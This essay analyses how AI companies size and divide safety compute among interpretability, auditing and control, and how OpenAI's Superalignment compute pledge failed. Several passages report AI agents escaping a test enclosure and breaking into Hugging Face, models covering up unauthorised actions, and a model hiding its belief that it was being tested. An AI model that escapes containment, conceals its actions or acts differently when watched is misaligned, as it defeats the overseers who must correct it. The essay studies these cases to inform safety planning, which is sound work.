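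The second half of the plan is harder to accept because it returns safety research to 5% just before the stage where Gan places three quarters of the danger. The plan works in Gan's main version because safety knowledge never goes out of date there. In practice some of it would, as maps of a model's internal patterns already do. In another version, where half the protection from the earliest research is gone by the end, a steady safety share of 14.5% leaves a 77% chance of catastrophe.

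A company also can't tell when it is halfway to an endpoint that nobody has reached. It can raise its safety share early, in line with the model, without promising to lower it on a schedule.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

The compute for safety can also come from capability research. This slows the arrival of stronger models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one. It also keeps each model in use longer, which adds some danger. In the main case, the benefit of more time for safety knowledge outweighs the added danger, so moving a point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more danger than moving a point from customers.

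But the delay also hurts customers. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that capability research will free up when the period ends. The second delay matters less if those chips are poorly suited to answering customers' requests, as chips and data centres built for training may be.

The table gives Gan's comparison for a company that already has the 14.8% safety share. The first two columns of numbers use the model's own scale, so only their relative sizes matter.

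| Source of the extra safety compute | Danger removed | Services lost | Danger removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Taking safety compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute after capability research stops. Above that share, customers lose a lot from delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now. Below it, it is better to slow capability research. Customers end up with 95% if they can use all the freed chips and stay at 45% if they can use none, so the two cases in the table fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

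The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change from the main case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no compute of its own | 75.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
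| The value of extra customer compute falls off much faster | 239.9% |
| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

A higher threshold favours taking compute from capability research. Above 95%, capability research is the better source even if customers can use every freed chip. The third row reflects that a company with a lot of compute already in capability research loses little time by giving up a point of it. In the sixth row, customers have already given up so much that taking more from them would cause a large loss. The assumed chance of catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold.

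Anthropic may already be in the range where extra safety compute should come from capability research. With the other assumptions unchanged, that range begins when capability research has more than 64% of compute. According to the company's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work. But not all of the 73% is capability research, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

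There is also a financial reason to take compute from capability research rather than from customers. The model leaves it out because it contains no prices. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on compute. If at most 27% of that compute served paying customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $7 on average. The last dollar probably brought in less, but a company short of chips would still lose a lot of revenue by taking them from customers, and that revenue also pays for future safety research. Taking chips from capability research loses little revenue at first, though the company could lose sales later if its models fell behind.

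When the safety budget is modest, the source of the compute matters less than the timing. In the main case, the best twelve-stage plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 51.0% chance of catastrophe. Letting the plan also draw on capability research lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, even if customers can't use the freed chips. The source becomes important with a larger budget. If the plan is allowed to cut customers' services by 34.5%, drawing on both sources lowers the chance of catastrophe from 36.0% to 33.9% when customers can use the freed chips, and to 28.2% when they can't. Most of the cut to capability research then comes at the start, when models are least dangerous and a delay gives safety researchers more time before every later model.

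### Choosing a share when the models may be wrong

Gan's model has one company under a regulator's control, and rivals appear only as a rule that no model may arrive more than 12 months late. A company acting alone might lose its lead much sooner than that, and the model can't show whether its rivals would then speed up or be more careful. In the main version, the danger also ends when AI surpasses the top experts. If the danger instead continues at full strength past that point and fades only as safety knowledge grows, a 14.5% safety share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. No safety share that customers would tolerate is enough then, so the company would need to slow down or stop.

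Someone who distrusts the catastrophe figures can still use the simpler parts of the model, on how research speed responds to compute. Take a company like Anthropic, with 6% of its research compute in safety, and suppose that capability research gives up all the extra chips. The company might double the safety share or raise it to a third:

| Safety share of research compute | Compute left for other research | Rate of safety learning | Delay over 18 months |
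|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 1.00 | None |
| 12% | 88% | 1.21 | About 11 days |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.68 | About 2 months |

The delays depend on the square root in the equation for capability and on compute doubling every six months, but not on any estimate of danger. If research speed were proportional to compute, a much harsher assumption, raising the share to a third would delay the company by a little under three months, and doubling the share would delay it by about two weeks.

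This makes a doubling easy to defend. Opponents have to argue that the company can't spare two weeks in a year and a half, or that its safety researchers couldn't use the chips. A one-third share is harder to justify, because two or three months can be a large part of a company's lead over a rival. It would be easier to justify if rivals made the same change.

The learning column is the weakest part of the calculation, because Gan assumed the square root there without measuring it. A company can test this assumption by raising the safety share in steps. Before each increase, the safety team would list the experiments it can't run for lack of compute and say what decision each one could change. Six months later, the company would check how many the team had run and whether any had led the company to delay a release or fix a fault. If most of the new chips had sat idle, the next increase should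 go to hiring.

The company should also record how much its safety work speeds up capability research. Gan used 13 versions of the model to test choosing a fixed share without knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research barely affected the best choice. In the ten versions where safety work didn't also advance capability, the chosen share always came within 0.3 percentage points of the best result possible with full knowledge. When a fifth of the compute spent on safety also acted as capability research, the gap grew to 4 to 6 points under the main service budget. This spillover shortens the delay and reduces the loss to customers, so the company could have given safety a larger share than it chose.

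## Dividing the safety budget among interpretability, auditing and control

After setting its safety budget, a company has to divide it among kinds of research that produce results at different times. Control research can protect the company within months, but only while the company keeps running the resulting safeguards. Auditing research helps the company decide whether to release its next model. Interpretability research might eventually show whether a model's aims are good, though some of it has produced papers for years but few tools that a safety team would choose over simpler ones.

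### What interpretability money buys

The cost of interpretability research depends heavily on the method, and linear probes are among the cheapest. A linear probe multiplies each number in part of a model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, such as how likely a user is to mean harm. Researchers can set the weights with a few thousand labelled examples.

Sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, cost much more to train. So do natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that Anthropic researchers describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers train two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to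 rebuild the activity from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activity is to the original, the more information the description must contain. The tool's cost rises with the model's size because both parts are copies of the model.

Interpretability researchers are scarce too. Two entries in an online review of AI safety work, *Reverse engineering* and *Other interpretability*, estimate that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse engineering neural networks and 30 to 60 on other approaches to interpretability. A company that hired 20 people would enlarge the field by 8 to 15% if they were new to it, but not if they came from interpretability teams at other laboratories.

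In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) consider universities well suited to interpretability research, so a company gets the most from its own money by studying the unreleased models that universities can't access.

Companies can already use linear probes, but Amodei expected a general test for hidden problems to take five to ten years. When a method may take that long, a manager needs a way to judge it before it is finished. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this by comparing its main tool with a cheaper alternative on a practical task.

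### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers hoped the patterns would correspond to the concepts the model uses, but they had no list of the true concepts to check against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that didn't need such a list, which was whether the patterns could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small model Google has made public.

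The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources, and some disguised a harmful request, or made a harmless one look harmful, in ways the training prompts had not. This last set mattered most because real users will write prompts unlike a company's examples. The researchers expected a detector that used only a few meaningful patterns to ignore coincidences in the training prompts and so handle unfamiliar ones better.

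The linear probe did better. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used one autoencoder pattern couldn't sort even the training prompts well. One that used about 20 patterns handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

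The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information about harmful intent.

The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to improve the probe's training data. One pattern the autoencoders found, which separated harmful from harmless prompts, responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognising harm. The researchers corrected this and similar faults before training the probe.

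Smith and colleagues said these results alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups were finding much the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well as the autoencoders even at spotting poor data, a task where the autoencoders had looked promising. The DeepMind team suggested that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders and gave basic research on them lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

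Later evidence supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data they had built with known patterns. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the patterns, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A company that judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reproduced a model's activity would have thought they were working.

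*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team had changed its whole approach by December 2025, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that need solving before AGI arrives and on which progress can be measured. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), points to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

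The team cut one method but continued the broader line of research. A manager can make the same decision and use the same test. Before paying for a larger version of a tool, the manager can ask its developers to show that it beats the cheapest alternative at a job the safety team needs done.

### Anthropic shortens its horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how the company's models work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while turning the models' internal activity into text was going well.

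The change was also a response to changes in newer models. Companies often look for bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that if this continues, companies will increasingly need tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

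Interpretability tools may also help investigators learn what a model was "thinking" when it caused an incident. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A company therefore can't fund them by switching off its other monitors. The team also still does some basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

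DeepMind and Anthropic both moved towards practical work, but for reasons that affect a budget differently. DeepMind's results made one method seem less likely to succeed. Anthropic's announcement was also partly about the odds of success, but it reflected a greater need for quick results too, which is a reason to spend more on interpretability that can deliver them.

### Auditing before a release and after an accident

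The auditing budget pays for people to design tests and read the results, and for the compute to run those tests on a model many times. It also pays for practice models with planted faults, which a company can make by retraining an existing model. The audit team can use its findings as early as the company's next release decision.

Some of the best evidence for auditing is also evidence for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents on a benchmark in which they investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a tool that describes the model's internal activity did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported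 these findings with other methods. A model may behave better when it expects a test, so an auditor who doesn't notice that belief could trust the model too much.

In trials with planted faults, researchers know there is something to find, unlike in a real audit. One participant in O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025) thought auditors might be able to detect abilities they already suspected, but unexpected ones could be much harder to identify.

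Money can't make up for a lack of access to models. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their enclosures and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from Redwood and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Keeping a usable copy of any model involved in an accident would let investigators run new experiments on it, and would cost far less than training a model.

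Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to write tests their own models will pass. Paying an outside group to write the tests only partly solves this, because the group may want to be hired again. A company has good reason to cut a test if no result could lead it to delay a release or repair a fault. But if auditors keep missing planted faults, the company should first change their methods or give them more access, because cutting the audit budget would leave it with even less evidence about its next model.

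### Control pays off soonest but keeps costing money

Control research can start with a small team and existing models, and it doesn't have to wait for interpretability or auditing to succeed. But running the safeguards can cost far more than inventing them. If a monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the agents it watches, it adds 10% to the computing bill for those agents for as long as the company uses them. People also have to review its alerts, and some work will go more slowly.

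The July accident shows why the research budget and the operating budget need to match. According to Henry, OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. This is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. If it is right, the missing protection was operational, and another research project would not have provided it.

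Donors paid for much of the early work on control. O'Brien and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Redwood's funders. Google DeepMind and staff at the British government's AI Security Institute later endorsed the approach. A company can now adapt published methods to its own systems, but that work requires its engineers and access to the tools its agents use.

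A company could spend less on control if it gave AI agents less important work, or if it had strong evidence that their aims were good. If it found that its models had become too capable for its safeguards to contain, more research might help eventually, but in the meantime the company would need to give the models less freedom.

### What companies published and what experts wanted

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, looked for gaps in what companies had published. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, and put each into a single category:

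| Category | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% |
| Practice models with planted faults | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% |
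| Control | 0% |

There were 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on auditing, counting tests for dangerous properties and practice models as auditing. The true gap may have been wider. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data missed about half of his team's interpretability papers from the period.

The mapping is now out of date, and companies have since started working on control. Delaney and colleagues had expected them to if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, up to March 2025.

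The same institute's *Expert Survey* asked what researchers thought would be most useful. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and got ratings from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. The participants rated topics they knew from a list of 105, on two scales from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** whether solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion.
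- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gave each topic a "promise" score of up to 25. Forecasting new abilities came first, with 21.25, and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second, with 20.22. Several other topics in the top 15 belong to the three lines:

| Rank | Topic | Line | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
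|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | Auditing | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | Control | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | Auditing | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| 12 | Understanding how models reason | Interpretability | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | Interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
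| 15 | Control of untrusted models | Control | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |

Small differences in rank mean very little, because only four people rated control of untrusted models. One more importance point from one of them would have raised it from 15th to joint ninth. The topic "understanding how models reason" strictly shouldn't be on the list, because it doesn't meet the minimum of 4 that O'Brien and colleagues set for both ratings. The preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more reliable, because it shows up across many topics.

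The survey's figure of $10 million suits a donor better than an AI company, because it equals two to three days of Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute. O'Brien and colleagues thought that a deep understanding of models would probably need larger programmes lasting several years. The largest companies can afford such programmes, so a low tractability score is a weaker reason for them not to fund this research.

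### The case for research that pays off late

Supporters of long-range research can reply that companies should put their protected money where the payoff is slowest. Customers and product teams will push for practical monitors anyway, but no product launch depends on a theory of how networks work. Delaney and colleagues judged each category of research by whether it would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected companies to go on neglecting systems that are safe by design, partly because this foundational work doesn't fit their shorter-term priorities well. But they also expected little work on practice models with planted faults, which can pay off quickly but may alarm the public or attract regulation, so slow payoff is only one of several causes of neglect.

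Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives a reason to think companies may be abandoning basic interpretability too early. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, almost none of the units in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cases like this helped convince researchers that they needed tools such as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the last-layer units are easy to interpret.

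Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, believes the same is true of the largest language models, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers can study networks directly, and the poor results from sparse autoencoders are only weak evidence about the prospects of the whole field.

Companies have not ignored such research. Interpretability was the second-largest category in the 2024 mapping. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership in 2026, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The claim that companies neglect this research is more convincing as a warning about the next few years, now that teams at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to shorter projects.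 Outside funders can fill part of the gap. A company that wants to help should set aside a fixed amount for long-range work, because such work will usually lose funding if projects are chosen for quick results.

### Dividing 100 units

A worked example shows how much these arguments should move a budget. Suppose a company has 100 units to divide and expects AI to surpass the top human experts in either two years or six. It counts only the protection it gets before then. All the inputs are invented:

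| | Interpretability | Auditing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the work succeeds | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Wait for results | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Part of two years left to use them | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Part of six years left to use them | 75% | 83% | 92% |

Each line's weight is the product of the value, the chance and the time left. With two years to go, interpretability's weight is 10 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1, while auditing and control each have a weight of 1.5. The benefit from a line is its weight times the square root of the units it gets, so each added unit helps less than the one before. The best split gives the lines units in proportion to the squares of their weights, here 1, 2.25 and 2.25, because the last unit in every line then adds the same benefit.

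The first row of the next table gives the results for these inputs, and the other rows change one assumption at a time. Each cell lists the units for interpretability, auditing and control in that order. Some cells add up to 99 because of rounding.

| Change | Two years | Six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 / 41 / 41 | 48 / 34 / 18 |
| Interpretability's chance of success falls to 20% | 5 / 47 / 47 | 19 / 53 / 28 |
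| Four units of interpretability also do the work of one unit of auditing | 30 / 31 / 39 | 74 / 10 / 16 |
| The chances for auditing and control both halve | 47 / 26 / 26 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| Interpretability takes five years | 0 / 50 / 50 | 4 / 62 / 33 |

A longer timeline favours interpretability because the company has more time to use the results. Disappointing results like DeepMind's can cancel much of that advantage, but only if they lower the odds of success for the whole line of research and not just for one tool. The third row shows the kind of overlap that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, where an interpretability tool also improves audits. Its assumption that the shared tools arrive as early as other auditing results favours interpretability.

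The fourth row is close to Lindsey's concern. Auditors and monitors both rely partly on a model's written reasoning, so both could become less effective if models stopped writing it down. Interpretability should then get nearly half the budget even with only two years left, if it delivers within 18 months. Long-range research fares worst in the last row, where a five-year project gets nothing on the short timeline and very little on the longer one. With 15 years to go, it would get 38 units.

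The exact split matters less than it appears to from the table. With the original inputs, a company that plans for six years but has only two loses about 6% of the possible benefit, as does one that plans for two years but has six. Dividing the money equally loses less than 2% on either timeline. But if the interpretability team spends its equal share on a five-year project and the company has only two years, the loss is 18%. The team's choice of project can therefore matter more than whether it gets 20 units or 40.

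These small losses depend on the square root, which makes the first units in each line of work very productive, but real teams may need a minimum size. If interpretability produced nothing with fewer than 25 units, the 18 it gets on the two-year timeline would be wasted. The company would still do about 10% better by giving interpretability 25 units than by dropping it.

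## Making an allocation hold inside the company

A safety budget does little good if researchers never get the computing power they were allocated. The fullest public account of a failed allocation concerns Superalignment, a safety team that OpenAI announced in July 2023 and closed ten months later.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The team's task was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, and hoped to solve its main technical parts in that time. This effort would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

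Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside, relying on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but Kahn reported that executives routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total compute never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a study of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

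Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account implies that the allocation depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, but if the shortage came earlier, even he couldn't secure it.

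Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received only 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 investigation quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

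OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike's posts, thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The New Yorker's sources believed that OpenAI had kept the better chips for work that made money, which the company disputed. After the article appeared, a member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as roon wrote that the team was one of the company's largest and most "compute rich" research programmes. roon was describing 2026, so the claim can be true even if OpenAI broke its promise in 2023.

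Most of the people who described the shortage were anonymous, and the two groups of sources may overlap. But Leike complained under his own name, and the two investigations, published almost two years apart, agree on the main point.

### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with the bulk of the compute in the fourth.

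Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total compute then tripled every year. That is close to the recent pace, since OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 was about seven times what it spent on compute in 2024. The table shows the units for safety in each year and, in brackets, their share of the company's total that year. The last row shows what safety would get if OpenAI had instead promised a fifth of whatever compute it has each year.

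| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20% of current compute each year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

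The most generous reading of OpenAI's words gives four times as much computing power as the least generous. But even 80 units would be only 2% of the 4,000 units the company would use over the four years, because "secured to date" fixed the amount while the company's total computing power grew. Anyone who took "20%" to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing over that period would have expected 800 units, ten times as much.

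The wording also makes the reported 1 to 2% harder to interpret, because that figure is a share of the company's total compute, not of the July 2023 stock. If the total had barely grown by the time the sources had in mind, the team was getting far less than 5% of the original stock. If the total had already tripled, 1 to 2% would come to between 3 and 6 units, roughly what the second row requires. So the figure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the weakest version of its promise. Murati's reported answer is stronger evidence, since an executive who thought the company was on schedule would be unlikely to call the commitment unrealistic. The third reading is the worst for a safety team, because nobody could have shown until the fourth year that OpenAI was behind, and the team was gone within the first year.

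### Terms that would have settled the argument

A company that wants its safety allocation to last can start by setting it as a percentage of current R&D compute, recalculated every quarter, so that it grows with the company. The allocation also needs a minimum number of chip-hours, because R&D compute can shrink when managers move chips to serving customers, and the safety team's compute would otherwise shrink with it. Setting the minimum for each quarter prevents the company from putting off most of the compute until the last year of the commitment.

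The company also has to say which teams or projects the allocation covers. OpenAI wrote that Superalignment was its "chief basic research bet" but that it expected many teams to contribute, including some that would bring new methods into products. It could have counted those teams' work toward the 20%, so a researcher on the Superalignment team could not tell how much of the pledge was meant for their team. Listing the qualifying projects would have made this clear.

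A safety team given older chips can receive its promised share of a company's chips but only half that share of its computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 new chips and 1,000 old ones, and an old chip does a third as much work in an hour. Together they do as much work as 1,333 new chips. A safety team with 200 of the old chips has 10% of the company's chips but only 5% of its computing power. Old chips may also have too little memory to efficiently run the newest models, which safety researchers inside a company most need to study. The company should therefore measure the allocation by work done rather than by number of chips, and guarantee the team some time on the newest hardware.

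Somebody must be able to override the allocation in an emergency, since a company may need every available chip to restore a failed service or investigate a break-in. At OpenAI, the executives who turned down the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of the company's research and technology, and the team had no one else to ask. A better procedure would not treat a product deadline as an emergency. It would require a written reason, an end date, the return of the borrowed chip-hours, and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the next launch.

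A safety team's need for compute also varies over time, so the rules have to cover chips it isn't using. A team that loses whatever it hasn't used by the end of the quarter has a reason to run pointless jobs. Letting managers take idle chips gives them a reason to delay approvals so that chips sit idle. The company could let the team lend 40 unused units to other researchers and get 40 back the next quarter. But it should limit how long the team can save them, because unlimited saving would bring back the problem of compute that always arrives in the last year.

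### Reserved chips or a place in the queue

A company can deliver the allocation in two main ways. In a shared queue, every team submits its jobs to the same pool of chips, and a scheduling program runs those with the highest priority first. A ring-fenced allocation reserves resources for safety research, and managers can't move them to another purpose without following a set procedure.

The queue wastes less computing power than a reserve. If a company reserves 100 of its 1,000 chips for a safety team that uses 70 on average, an average of 30 chips, or 3% of the total, sit idle. The queue also suits large experiments. A team that needs 400 chips for one week can't run the job on a reserve of 100, even though the reserve provides the same number of chip-hours over four weeks.

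But a place in the queue helps only if the jobs keep their priority, which managers can lower in minutes. If a launch team's jobs all become urgent, safety jobs may wait for weeks even if nobody decided to cut the safety budget. The "flex" requests at OpenAI had a similar weakness, since an executive with other uses for the chips had to decide on each one.

The two methods can work together. For example, the safety team might own 100 chips' worth of time and let other teams use whatever it leaves idle, provided their jobs save their progress and stop when the safety team wants the chips back. For larger experiments, the safety team trades several weeks of its reserve for one week of a bigger share. The interruptions disrupt capability researchers' work somewhat, but the company avoids most of the idle time. The company can also treat longer waits for safety jobs than for other jobs of the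 same size as a simple warning sign.

Anthropic's reserved minimum of compute for model development already works this way. A minimum for safety research within that amount would work the same way. The difficulty is more political than technical, because the safety minimum would limit the people who run model development.

### Separate teams and embedded staff

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. But there is a real argument for the change, as the title suggests. Researchers who work beside the people training a model learn about problems earlier and can change the training itself. A separate team may write good papers that product engineers don't read, or build monitors that nobody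 uses.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that must run every day, such as the monitors that weren't running when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A safety engineer in the group testing those agents, with authority to stop the tests, might have noticed.

Embedded safety staff have a different weakness. If a product manager decides their pay and promotion, they have a reason to spend a busy month on the launch and leave slower safety work for later. Their time is also hard to count, so a company can cut its safety effort without closing a team. A separate team has its own budget and leader, and outsiders notice when it disappears. Research into models' hidden aims or inner workings therefore belongs in a separate team, while the engineers who run monitors and release tests should sit with the people building the models. Those engineers can still report to the head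 of safety, who would decide their promotions.

OpenAI has since closed other teams, including its AGI-readiness team, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. According to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's findings, OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

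roon replied that closures usually have more to do with people than with functions, and that colleagues still look for deceptive behaviour and study ways of supervising models' reasoning, much as the Superalignment team did. Mowshowitz accepts that this is useful work but sees it mostly as improving today's models, with the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. A list of closed teams can't settle this. If OpenAI published the chip-hours and staff behind each kind of work before and after a reorganisation, outsiders could see whether the work had survived.

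### What binds OpenAI's leaders

Internal rules last only as long as the people in charge respect them, so it matters who can hold those people to account. In October 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. One requires directors making safety and security decisions to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the conversion, considers this the most important concession.

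Whether this protects a research budget depends on what counts as a safety decision, and OpenAI hasn't published a definition. The directors can't defend refusing chips to a safety team by pointing to lost revenue if the refusal counts as a safety decision, but they can if it counts as ordinary budgeting. None of the concessions the campaign describes reserves compute for safety research.

The non-profit that appoints the company's directors also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand precautions and stop a model's release. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other releases. He said the company hadn't resisted. This is good evidence that the committee can affect a release. A gradual loss of research chips is harder to catch, because there is no single date when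 the committee has to look at it.

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of how OpenAI was following the agreements found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee is made up of part-time board members. Kolter was the only non-profit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second such director, and after ten months it hadn't. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a business that buys OpenAI's services. These are a critic's findings, and the committee may do more than the public can see.

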